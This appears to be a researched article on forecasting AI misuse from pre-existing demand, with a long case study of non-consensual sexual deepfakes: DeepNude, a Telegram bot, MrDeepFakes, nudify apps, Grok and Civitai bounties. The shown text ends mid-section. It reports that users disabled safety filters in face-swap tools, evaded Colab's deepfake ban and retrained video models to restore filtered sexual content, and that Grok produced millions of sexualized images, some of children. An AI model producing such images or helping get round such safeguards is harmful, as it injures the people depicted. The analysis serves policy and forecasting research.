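# Forecasting AI misuse from the demand that already exists for it

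## What it means to forecast misuse from existing demand

Forecasting AI misuse means estimating which harmful purposes people will use AI systems for and how widespread each misuse will become. Most of the work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The image generator Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, and the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought such systems to the general public. Misuse soon followed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deception and fraud with AI-generated content among the harms that general-purpose AI already causes.

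Much of this misuse met demand that existed before the technology. People commissioned fake nudes, bought tools for fraud and watched shocking videos before anyone could generate such things by typing a sentence. The question is whether a forecaster in mid-2022 could have identified the misuses that grew by looking only at what people were already trying to get, without considering what the coming models would be able to do. Here, "before" means before those two releases.

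### Starting from the model or from people

AI developers mostly use capability-based forecasts, which start from what an AI system can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a procedure in which researchers write tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability and test the model on them. If the model scores poorly, they argue that misuse is implausible and that no safeguards are necessary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern as a set of "if-then scenarios", in which a score above some threshold triggers extra protections.

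If a test brings out what a model can really do, a low score shows that the model cannot do the task and so cannot help anyone else do it. A high score supports a much weaker inference about misuse. Murray and colleagues object that developers who rely on thresholds never measure risk itself and ignore how attackers behave. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, adoption also depends on factors outside the model, since an ability has to cut offenders' costs, let them reach more victims, spare them the need for expertise or get them past defences. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied AI adoption using a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals take up, and give the comparison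 of Rowhammer, an elaborate attack on computer memory that researchers know well but ordinary criminals hardly ever use.

A demand-based forecast starts from what people already want and where they are stuck. It can use the same model as a forecast based on AI capabilities. Murray and colleagues break the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first estimate all four without AI, from threat intelligence and historical cases, and then use test scores and expert judgement to estimate how AI changes them. The no-AI baseline is already evidence about demand. A demand-based forecaster adds a view on which of the four numbers could still change.

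Forecasting from existing demand may not work for autonomous cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models AI-enabled cyberattacks as a fraction added to an existing baseline, with the caveat that fully autonomous attacks at machine speed might not scale with that baseline. The volume of attacks could then depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack, and a 2022 count of would-be attackers would be a poor guide to it.

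### Existing demand, unmet demand and the limiting step

Existing demand is evidence that people sought, paid for or watched something before generative AI made it easier to produce, such as search logs, sales, paid requests and view counts. Unmet demand is demand that price, required skill, time or risk holds back, and it could grow into use if these fall. It is harder to see because it consists of things that did not happen, so a forecaster has to infer it from traces such as high prices, unfulfilled requests or crude home-made versions of what people want.

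A forecast also depends on where the forecaster looks for demand. *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* is an early attempt to measure the market for deepfakes, realistic AI-made fakes of real people. The researchers examined more than 200 marketplaces, forums and channels on the deep and dark web, the parts of the internet that ordinary search engines do not reach. They found one notable seller and concluded that demand there for making videos was very low. But they had mostly counted English-language sellers. Sellers could be scarce because there are few buyers, but it is equally possible that buyers shop on the open web or that nobody has yet learned to serve them.

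The limiting step is the one whose cost or difficulty keeps a misuse from growing. It may be making the content, reaching people or collecting the money. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, give an unusually clear example, the theft of online-banking passwords from American consumers. Passwords were plentiful. Researchers who examined Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 banking credentials in ten days. Getting the money out was the hard part, because banks can trace and reverse an online transfer. The thief therefore needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the stolen money and forwards it through an irreversible channel such as Western Union. In the paper's example, the thief sends $9,000 to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 back. When the bank reverses the original transfer, the mule loses $8,100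 and the thief keeps the money that was wired.

Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate from the network company Cisco that stolen credentials might outnumber the available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. Sellers also asked 5% or less of the account balance for stolen credentials, which makes little sense if emptying the account is easy. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of a completed sale, however. In such a market, a tool that recruits mules could have a much larger effect than one that steals passwords for free, which changes almost nothing.

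A sudden shortage sometimes shows which step limits a kind of misuse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked at phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, which counts such attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then an abrupt fall. It attributed the fall to Freenom closing a programme that gave away web domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails is probably not what limits phishing, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI.

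### Who does the demanding

Some people want the product itself, like a student who wants an essay or someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate. Getting it takes money, time and skill, and they risk being found out. When these barriers fall, they can immediately use more, and people who were put off before can start.

An offender who buys a tool to use on victims, by contrast, wants money, and the tool is one input among several. Economists call this derived demand, because demand for the tool depends on demand for what it helps to make. Hughes and colleagues describe the cybercrime underground as a trade in ready-made services, scripts and templates, which most offenders buy or copy rather than build. They report that AI had made its main difference in schemes that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some romance scams. Low-skilled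 offenders got little from AI coding tools because pre-made scripts already did the job. In a market like this, the forecaster needs to find out what offenders need that existing tools don't provide.

Viewers of a shocking video give it their attention, but they usually paid no money for it even before AI. Cheaper production therefore cannot lower their price much and can only change what is available to watch.

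The distinction can apply within a single type of misuse. Two people may use the same app to make a fake nude, one to look at it and the other to blackmail the person it depicts, but the blackmailer still has to frighten the victim and collect the payment.

### What a fall in cost does to use

The link between cost and use is price elasticity, which measures how strongly the amount of something people use responds when its total cost changes. Let c0 be the total cost before AI, c1 the total cost after it, and e the elasticity, written as a positive number. If e stays constant, use grows by the factor

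(c0/c1)^e

With e = 0, cost makes no difference. With e = 1, halving the cost doubles the use.

Take two invented cases, both with e = 0.5, in which AI cuts the cost of production by 99%.

A custom fake portrait costs $100, of which $90 is for making the image and $10 covers finding someone to do it and the risk of exposure. AI cuts the $90 to $0.90, so the total falls to $10.90, a reduction by a factor of about 9.2. Use grows with the square root of that factor, so it roughly triples.

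A fraud also costs $100 per attempt, but only $10 of that pays for producing the fake material. The other $90 pays for reaching victims and moving the money. AI cuts the $10 to $0.10, which lowers the total to $90.10. The ratio of old cost to new is 1.11, and use rises by about 5%.

The technical advance is the same in both cases. Making production free would barely help the fraudster, since the other $90 remains. Halving that $90 as well would raise the number of frauds by about 49% over the starting point. A forecast therefore depends more on the limiting step than on the quality of the fakes, and it would need to be redone if AI took over the tedious parts of crime. Hughes and colleagues name administration, cashing out and customer management as a key barrier to scale for many criminal businesses.

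Alfred Marshall reasoned about cost shares in *Principles of Economics* (1890). He observed that plasterers' wages are a small part of the expense of building a house, so even a 50% rise in them would reduce demand for houses very little. By the same logic, cheaper plasterers would not set off a building boom. Caulkins and Reuter give a criminal example in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010). Prices in the countries where cocaine and heroin originate are only 1–2% of retail prices in rich countries, so if source prices rose fivefold and dealers passed on just the extra dollars, retail prices would rise 4–8%. Caulkins and Reuter also report that wild swings in the price of Peruvian coca leaf have had little or no observable effect on the price of crack in Los Angeles.

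An elasticity of 0.5 is only a plausible guess for an illicit good. The National Research Council's *Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (2010) gathers estimates of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for marijuana and 0.4 to 1.0 for cocaine. These mostly measure changes in how many people use a drug at all, so total consumption, which also depends on how much each user takes, could respond more strongly. The estimates are also sensitive to modeling choices. In one analysis, the estimate for cocaine rose from 0.13 to 1.73 when the economist changed how he accounted for trends over time.

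Elasticity also varies in practice. Marshall warned that ordinary demand curves are of practical use only near the current price, and a 99% cut falls far outside that range. One study in the review *Characteristics that influence purchase choice for cannabis products* tested prices from $0 to $160 per joint and found that buyers responded weakly to price up to $15 and strongly above it. Use of something that starts out very expensive might therefore grow faster than the formula predicts when its price first drops. Users also differ in ways that averages hide. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of AI use on the platform OpenRouter, found that demand for AI models was insensitive to price overall, but that hobbyists strongly favored cheap models.

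So the two examples only illustrate a mechanism. For audience content, the formula also needs an upper limit, because it lets use rise indefinitely as cost approaches zero, while people have only so many hours to watch. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, partly because attention is finite. A forecaster of shock content should therefore predict views and treat the number of uploads separately. Offenders also face limits. Florêncio and Herley point out that each new thief divides the takings further, while banks and browser makers respond to the thefts and shrink the total.

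### Testing the method on the past

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past evidence only and compares its answer with what happened. For misuse of generative AI, the same five questions apply to every case:

1. What could someone have measured before late 2022? Sales, searches and complaints from the time count. Demand that somebody noticed only after the misuse took off does not.
2. What did that evidence imply, given the limiting step?
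3. What happened?
4. Was the change substitution or expansion? In substitution, AI replaces an older way of doing the same thing and the total stays about the same. In expansion, the total grows.
5. What would a capability-based forecast have predicted from the same date?

The question about substitution is the easiest to get wrong. AI-made fakes were rare before 2022, so a count of them will show steep growth almost regardless of what happened to fakes in general. The count has to cover the whole activity, with or without AI. Where no such count exists, a forecaster can estimate what the same thing would have cost without AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan did this for deceptive uses of AI in the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and none of their estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars.

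Scams, sexual images and shock content are the obvious cases to start with, but they come to mind because they grew, so they cannot test the method on their own. All three had a large following before 2022, but that does not show that the following caused the growth.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed how such reasoning fails in political science. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, among them Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments all tightly controlled labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among the East Asian countries alone, the relationship looked strong. It vanished when she included slow growers from the rest of the developing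 world, because governments there had repressed labour just as often. Her result removed the evidence that had made the theory look true, though she noted that it did not prove the theory false.

Existing demand could turn out the same way. Many things people wanted before 2022 may have hardly grown when AI made them cheaper, and a forecaster who studied only the successes would miss them. The East Asian sample would be biased even if the countries had been chosen only by region, because that region grew unusually fast. Choosing misuses from news reports or incident databases risks the same bias, because a misuse that never took off rarely appears in either.

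A fair test of the method needs to include misuses that had visible demand but grew little, as well as any that grew without visible demand, since both would count against it. The best source of cases is a list that someone made before the results were known.

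## Sexual images of real people made without their consent

There was evidence of demand for fake nudes well before late 2022. People edited, requested and viewed them for years before any software could make them automatically, and in 2020 investigators counted the users and output of an AI tool that did. This case was chosen for its growth, so it can show only whether the evidence pointed in the right direction and how much of the eventual scale a forecaster would have missed.

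### Celebrity fakes before AI

Before AI tools, people made these images with photo-editing software. The Conversation's *Celebrity fakes* describes YouTube videos that taught viewers to make fake nudes of celebrities in Photoshop, and others that showed how to remove the clothes from people in photographs. The main sites for these images also invited users to request fakes of new celebrities, and the requests left a record of unmet demand.

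One such site, CFake, opened in 2007 and ran until American authorities seized it in June 2026. By then, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (2026), it offered more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, had 200,000 user accounts and drew nearly four million views a month. A forecaster in mid-2022 would have found smaller totals, but the site was already fifteen years old. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that CFake presented its content as retouched photos of well-known people, and that its terms included a message to unhappy celebrities saying that practically every famous woman was on the site.

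Very little money was involved, so anyone who judged this demand by revenue would have dismissed it. French investigators seized cryptocurrency worth €48,521 from the alleged administrator and regard it as his advertising income.

AI entered the trade through face-swapping software, which puts one person's face on another person's body in a video. Hobbyists first gathered on a Reddit forum, and after Reddit banned it in 2018 they moved to a new site, MrDeepFakes. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that the vast majority of these depicted celebrities. Forecasters can't infer from that percentage how many people wanted such videos, but it does show what the technology was mostly used for. The pornographic share hardly changed afterwards. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024)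 cites a later estimate of 98%.

### DeepNude and the Telegram bot

The best evidence of demand from before 2022 comes from DeepNude, a desktop program launched on 23 June 2019 that could turn a photo of almost any clothed woman into a fake nude. Today's nudify apps do the same thing from a web page or a phone. In five days, DeepNude's website drew over 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads, and the overwhelmed owners took it offline. Some of those visitors were only curious, but there was nearly one download for every five visitors, even though the program needed a graphics card to run well.

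The shutdown had little effect on supply. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), of Sensity (formerly Deeptrace), report in *Automating Image Abuse* that the creators sold the licence for $30,000 that July, and that other people reverse-engineered the program and posted improved versions online. They investigated a bot on the messaging app Telegram that probably ran one of those versions. A user sent the bot a photo of a woman and got a fake nude back after a short wait. Remote servers did the processing, so users needed only a phone. The bot was free, but for about $1.50 users could buy 12 "premium coins" that removed watermarks and let them skip the queue.

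Between the bot's launch in July 2019 and the end of July 2020, users posted 104,852 of its images in two public channels. Sensity used this figure as an estimate of the number of women targeted, but it is a rough one because one woman can appear in several images and many users never posted theirs. Seven related channels had a combined membership of about 100,000, with some people certainly counted more than once.

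The growth figures are harder to interpret than the totals. The main channel grew by about a quarter, from roughly 37,000 members in early 2020 to 45,615 in July. Over the same six months, the number of images in the channel where users shared them rose from 4,940 to 24,168. Either each member was making more fakes or members had become more willing to post them. A forecaster who extrapolated from the images would have predicted much more growth than one who extrapolated from membership, which suggested a niche close to its limit.

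Sensity also reported a poll asking users whom they wanted to undress, in which 70% of the answers were private individuals and 16% were celebrities. The poll was voluntary, and another poll in the same channel found that 70% of users were in Russia and other former Soviet countries, so the respondents were not representative of internet users in general. But the posted images were consistent with the answers, since most of the women were not public figures and most of the source photos seemed to come from social media pages or private messages.

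All of this was public by October 2020. Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation of Telegram after Sensity disclosed its findings.

### Why the videos showed celebrities and the poll pointed to acquaintances

Deeptrace's count and Sensity's poll seem to describe different demand. Much of the difference comes from what the tools required. The Telegram bot needed only one photo, whereas experienced members of MrDeepFakes recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 images of a face, from many angles and with many expressions, before making a face-swap video. Such material exists for film actors but rarely for a colleague.

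MrDeepFakes allowed users to depict only celebrities with more than 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, according to Han and colleagues. Moderators enforced this loosely. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 271 fell short of the threshold, and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. Still, most videos on a site with such a rule will depict celebrities, whatever its users would prefer.

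Public counts of sexual fakes measure the ones that strangers want to see and miss demand that people satisfy in private. People upload fakes of actresses because strangers who recognise them will watch, and researchers then find the videos. A fake of a classmate interests the person who made it and perhaps a few others who know her, so it may never leave a phone.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a place where these restrictions are weaker, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users ask for fakes and others make them for free. In posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026, automated detectors found 24,105 sexual fakes. A classifier then separated celebrities from everyone else, counting anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. Non-celebrities accounted for 55.8% of the fakes, but the classifier was right on 88% of a hand-labelled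 test set, so its errors could change which group is the majority. The evidence from requests is clearer. A separate classifier sorted them, and those for non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities almost three to one.

Cui and colleagues call this a shift, contrasting the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier studies, but much of the apparent shift may come from where researchers looked. The earlier research they discuss covered places where celebrity material dominates, including one that banned everything else. Han and colleagues had already found that 14% of frequent targets did not meet the site's own standard for celebrity. In the Telegram poll, which opened in July 2019, a majority already favored private individuals. New tools still mattered because they made it easier to act on that preference.

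Deeptrace's figure alone would have led a forecaster to warn actresses and singers. A forecaster who had also read Sensity's report should have given the poll in it more weight than that figure when predicting who would be targeted, because the respondents were using a tool that could make a fake nude of any woman they had a picture of.

### What the evidence implied in mid-2022

For someone who wants a fake to look at, the main obstacle was making it, as with the custom portrait in the earlier cost example. Cheaper production should therefore increase use a great deal.

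People who wanted a convincing video but could not make it themselves could pay someone on MrDeepFakes to do it. Han and colleagues downloaded the site's public data in October and November 2023, including 42,986 video pages and 8,198 forum threads. They found 830 paid requests for deepfake videos from 707 buyers and closely read a random sample of 263. Few posts gave a price, because buyers and sellers usually negotiated in private. In the 58 that did, prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. The highest was a moderator's estimate for a scene that he thought AI could not handle. Moderators, some of whom sold videos themselves, warned buyers that any video priced below about $50 would be poor.

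At the average price, all 830 public requests would come to about $73,000. The true total is probably higher, since over 90% of buyers made only one public request and may have dealt privately afterwards. The market was still tiny for a site with 611,000 forum profiles and more than 1.5 billion video views. About one profile in 860 belonged to someone who had publicly offered to pay for a custom video. High prices may have held back demand, or most viewers may have been content with existing videos, as with ordinary pornography. The Telegram bot is some evidence that price mattered, because tens of thousands of people signed up within months when a custom fake was free and took no skill.

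The site's figures date from 2023, so a forecaster in 2022 could not have had them in this form, but the market was visible. Han and colleagues trace a rise in Google searches for sexual deepfakes to early 2021, at least a year before Stable Diffusion came out. Public requests on MrDeepFakes more than tripled from 2021 to the end of their data.

The same data show that demand differs by the nationality of the women depicted, and a forecaster has to compare views with uploads to see it. South Koreans, many of them K-pop singers, were the second-largest national group among the most-depicted people, at 11%. Videos under the site's "Korean" label made up about 18% of all its videos but drew only about 9% of the views, while those under the Indian and Bollywood label made up about 7% of the videos and drew 19% of the views. The categories overlap, and older videos have had longer to collect views.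 Still, creators seem to have met more of the demand for videos of Korean stars than of Indian ones, so cheaper production had more room to increase viewing of videos of Indian stars. The data don't show where the viewers lived.

A capability-based forecast made in mid-2022 could easily have gone wrong, because the general image models were not especially good at making sexual images of real people when they came out. Cui and colleagues cite tests in which Stable Diffusion's models readily produced sexual images from plain instructions but did less well at depicting a specific named person. A tester who asked for a nude of a named woman might have recorded a weak result and moved on. Users got around the weakness with small add-on files that each teach the model one person's appearance from as few as 20 photos, and shared them on sites such as Civitai.

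A forecaster who started from demand would have expected members of MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, to put effort into getting the tools they wanted. Members followed academic research and linked to the code of 43 papers. They shared nine modified copies of one face-swapping program, seven of which had its safeguards against sexual content disabled. When Google banned deepfake training on Colab, its free computing service, in May 2022, they were soon trading workarounds.

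People who had tried older tools such as DeepNude and been disappointed would value better pictures, an easier interface or support for video. It was reasonable to argue that new models such as Stable Diffusion would matter little, because free copies of DeepNude already existed. That was partly right for crude still images of women, but it underrated how much those improvements would matter.

### What happened

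Nudify apps became a business. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) examined 20 popular, easily found websites. Most explicitly offered to undress women rather than people in general. Their features ranged from removing clothes to depicting the person in a sexual position, and they accepted credit cards and cryptocurrency. Some charged as little as $0.06 per image.

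Mantzarlis (2025) and lead author Santiago Lakatos published the first estimate of the industry's revenue in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, for the news site Indicator. They reviewed 85 websites by hand, added data from outside services, and estimated revenue of up to $36 million a year. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind these images, repeats the figure as "over $36 million", presenting a maximum as a minimum. At the top of the estimate, the nudify sites take in more each day than all the public paid requests on MrDeepFakes would have cost at the average price. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of images, because free trials and six-cent pictures add so little to it.

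The largest figure is for Grok, the general-purpose chatbot on the social network X. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used it to generate 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, or about 270,000 a day. Users of the Telegram bot publicly posted about 270 images a day in its first year, a thousandth as many. "Sexualized" is a wider category than nude, and the Telegram figure omits images that users kept private, but these differences could not plausibly account for a gap of that size.

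The evidence from 2020 does not imply a number like this. The earlier tool was also free and also needed only one photo, so the cost and effort of making an image cannot explain the difference. But people had to hear about the bot, install Telegram, find the right channel and, on an iPhone, switch off a safety setting. Grok was already in front of X's users. After 2019, the limiting step for still images was finding a tool and being willing to be the sort of person who uses one, rather than making the images. A forecaster who still focused on the cost and effort of production would have got the direction right and the size badly wrong.

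Some AI-made fakes of celebrities replaced older kinds of fakes. A leading member of MrDeepFakes wrote that AI might have killed manual faking, and that faking in general had become more accessible and harder to make money from. Upload rates at CFake provide a rough check. The site's 307,000 items over nineteen years come to about 44 a day, and the Paris prosecutor's office puts its uploads at about 50 a day. If the higher figure describes the recent pace, CFake was adding fakes only slightly faster in the AI era than before. If it is also an average over the years, the two figures don't show a trend. Either way, one gallery with its own administrator could grow at a steady rate while people made far more fakes elsewhere.

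The case that AI expanded this abuse is much stronger for private individuals. People could already fake a neighbour in Photoshop, but it took skill and patience. Cui and colleagues found more than 13,000 fakes of non-celebrities over 41 days on a single 4chan board. Hobbyists with photo editors are unlikely to have made anywhere near that many for strangers, free of charge. Nobody counted such fakes before 2019, however, so the size of the increase is unknown.

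### Counts of images of children

The estimate for Grok includes 23,000 images of children, a little under 1% of the total. Sensity reported in 2020 that a limited number of the bot's public images seemed to show minors. These reports can't be used to establish a trend, because Sensity gave no figure and the Grok estimate covers eleven days on one service.

Reports to hotlines and police would give a longer time series, but they measure discovery as well as production. The count rises when people make more images, but also when platforms search harder, more companies are legally required to report, investigators get better at recognising AI output, or many people report copies of one file. Production can also rise without more reports, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home creates no record that a company could report. A rise in reports is therefore good evidence that the problem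 has reached more places where people look for it, but weaker evidence of how fast production is growing. An estimate of what one service generated, like the one for Grok, comes closer to measuring production, and repeating it with the same method would show a trend.

Surveys of victims avoid some of these problems because the answers do not depend on a platform's diligence. Researchers can also ask the same question again in later years. Mantzarlis cites a survey by the charity Save the Children in which one in five young people in Spain said someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were minors. However, respondents can only report fakes they know about, and some may be repeating rumours.

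### Did supply create the demand?

If the difficulty of finding a tool holds people back, then sellers who advertise these tools may be creating the demand that forecasters think they are measuring. For example, a boy who had never thought of making a fake nude image of a classmate might see an advertisement and try it. On this view, the evidence from 2020 reflects early marketing, and the growth after 2022 reflects more marketing.

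Some evidence supports the objection. Sensity's polls indicate that many of the Telegram bot's users came from VK, Russia's largest social network, and others from promotion in other Telegram channels. The investigators found over 380 VK pages devoted to explicit deepfakes, many of which claimed to offer similar bots. On 4chan, Cui and colleagues conclude that a small group of makers drives up the number of requests. Some makers open threads with a menu of effects and rules for taking part, and the most prolific produced 780 items in the 41 days. Requests made in response to such offers are poor evidence of what people wanted beforehand.

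Other buyers made requests that nobody had invited. MrDeepFakes prohibited requests for non-celebrities, but eight buyers in the sample of 263 said outright that their target was not a celebrity. One named a girl he liked and another his partner. Sellers replied to both, and the second buyer posted that he had received his video within a week. These are only a few people, but advertising does not explain why they offered money for something the site forbade. DeepNude's first week also suggests that demand already existed. The app was downloaded 95,000 times in five days, so many people were ready to use it, even if they learned about it through publicity.

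Evidence about schools does not settle whether apps created the demand for these fakes or met demand that already existed. The Spanish survey shows that such fakes are common among young people, but not why people made them. Pupils are unlikely to commission a video for $87.50 or spend weeks learning face-swapping software, so under either theory the fakes would spread in schools only after cheap apps appeared. Economists would count someone who makes a fake only when it is free as part of the demand at a price of zero. The objection needs a stronger claim, that some users would have had no interest at any price until somebody suggested it. The distinction is irrelevant to victims but matters a great deal to forecasters, because people with no prior interest leave no searches, requests or purchases to find in advance.

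Crackdowns on advertising partly test whether advertising drives demand. Google banned advertisements for deepfake porn services, and Meta announced action against nudify apps in June 2025. The following month, Mantzarlis still described the industry as resilient, with millions of people visiting its sites. If advertising were the main source of demand, a serious loss of it should have hurt the industry more. The test is weak, because some advertisements get past the bans and established services need less advertising than new ones.

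Demand for fakes of celebrities clearly existed before the apps, because people were requesting them in the Photoshop era. For fakes of acquaintances, the evidence of demand before 2019 is thin. It amounts to little more than tutorials on removing clothes from a photo, and the surge of users in 2019 came at the same time as the tool. Advertising and easy access probably account for much of the later use.

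### Video

Forecasters can apply the same reasoning to video before the outcome is known. Demand clearly exists, since face-swap videos drew over a billion views on one site when they were still laborious to make. Forecasters need to judge whether video generators will follow the path of image generators, where developers released a downloadable model, hobbyists adapted it for sexual content, others wrote guides, and people without technical skill then started using it.

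By early 2026 much of this had happened. Videos made up 34% of the fakes Cui and colleagues found, and a single downloadable model, Wan, accounted for two thirds of those videos. Its developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of the training data, but users added it back through further training. One guide explained how to cut the time needed to make a clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to 5.

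Price and memory requirements still limit the use of video. Most clips lasted between five and eight seconds. Generating one through a commercial service cost about 17 times as much as generating an image, and running a video model at home took three times as much graphics memory as running an image model. On a demand-based forecast, video's share should rise as prices and memory requirements fall.

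Private individuals also appeared sooner in video than they had in images. The image models needed an add-on file for each person, which was easier to make for celebrities because there are plenty of photos of them. Video models can animate a single picture. Non-celebrities appeared in 60% of the videos, compared with 53% of the images.

### Site closures and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The United States enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish a sexually explicit forgery of an identifiable adult without consent if the subject matter is not of public concern and the posting is meant to cause harm or causes it (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Offenders face up to two years in prison, and platforms have 48 hours to remove material after someone flags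 it (Malwarebytes, *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds*, 2026).

MrDeepFakes closed in the same month, possibly for reasons unrelated to the Act. According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, the site's closing notice cited lost data and a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn, without naming the provider or explaining why it withdrew.

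A year later, federal prosecutors charged two men under the Act with posting thousands of fakes. The victims included the defendants' acquaintances as well as celebrities and elected officials, according to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. In June 2026, CFake became the first domain seized under the Act. In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had used a court order to seize the domains of 12 sites that depicted 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026).

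These actions took large collections offline, which matters to the people in them. Their effect on the total is unknown because nobody counted all such fakes before and after. The 4chan data show a busy exchange in early 2026, after the Act had passed and MrDeepFakes had gone. Removal also works poorly against the tools. Nearly all the explicit add-on models that 4chan users shared were on one archive site. Of those the archive had copied from elsewhere, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once.

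Commercial apps have more to lose because they depend on other companies' services. Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 nudify sites and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. The apps also need a way to take payments. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that one network of such apps disguised its business from financial and online service providers that prohibit it, which suggests that losing those providers would hurt. Han and colleagues similarly found that although skilled users evaded Google's Colab ban, it made deepfakes more expensive and may have turned away people with less money or skill.

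Closing galleries limits how far fakes can spread, and celebrity fakes depend on spreading. It does not stop someone who makes a fake nude from a colleague's photo and keeps it on his phone. The Act does not cover this either, because it punishes publication.

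## Paid requests for images on Civitai

Civitai, a website launched in November 2022, lets people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Since October 2023, its users have also posted bounties, which are public requests offering a reward for an image or an image-making tool. Bounties show exactly what people want and what they would pay for it, which views and downloads seldom do. These records begin a year too late for a backtest from mid-2022, but they can help a forecaster who relies on requests, such as the older ones for celebrity fakes, judge how closely requests match what people go on to do.

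### LoRA files and bounties

Most of the files on Civitai are add-ons, chiefly LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which teach an image model a particular person, style or pose. An image model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights, and changing all of them to teach it one new face takes a great deal of memory. LoRA leaves the original table W fixed and trains only two much smaller tables, B and A. The software adds their product to the original, so the model runs on W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, whereas B and A together hold only 16,000 if B has eight columns and A has eight rows. The resulting file works only with a compatible full model, but a user can load several at once, such as one for an actress's face and another for a sexual act.

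Someone who can't make such a file can post a bounty with a title, a description and example images. The reward is in Buzz, Civitai's virtual currency, which sells at 1,000 units to the dollar. Other users submit entries, and the person who posted the bounty chooses one or more winners.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected the 4,847 public bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA, a tool that can make any number of pictures, and 30% asked for finished images. Requesters usually got what they asked for, since 84% of the bounties ended in an award.

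Rewards were small, averaging $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for the rest, and totaled about $27,000. The standard deviation was over $10 in both groups, so a few generous rewards probably pulled the averages up. Comments suggest that some requesters paid additional entrants privately, which would make the true total higher. The rewards were enough to attract makers, but some requesters might have been willing to pay much more. Even so, a bounty typically cost far less than a custom video on MrDeepFakes.

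Few Civitai users posted a bounty. The site had about 3 million registered users by November 2024, so even if every bounty had come from a different person, fewer than one user in 600 would have posted one.

### The rise in explicit requests

Civitai rates images on a scale from PG to XXX, and Ghosh and colleagues first counted a bounty as not safe for work if any of its example images was rated R or above. 43% of bounties met this test, and 17% had at least one XXX image. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4.1, to assign a theme to each of the remaining 2,752 bounties, after checking it against a human's labels for 150 bounties. Some of the remaining bounties had harmless example images but asked for explicit material in their text, and adding these brought the total to 48%. The R rating also covers graphic violence, so not all of this demand was sexual. The next largest theme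 was fictional characters, at 30%.

The explicit share rose steadily, passing half of each week's requests by September 2024 and continuing to climb. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, also found a rise in the unsafe share of more than 40 million images that users had posted on the site, from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They counted everything above PG as unsafe, including people in revealing clothes, so their 80% is not directly comparable with the bounty study's 48%.

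Neither study can distinguish a change in what users wanted from a change in who used the site. People who wanted ordinary pictures could increasingly get them from commercial generators. If they left Civitai, the explicit share of requests would have risen even without more demand for explicit images. A forecaster would need the number of explicit requests per week as well as their share.

### Why only 24 requests for real people were openly explicit

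Ghosh and colleagues found 323 bounties for images or AI models of real people, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. Only 24 of the 323 counted as explicit, so requesters seem to have rarely wanted sexual fakes.

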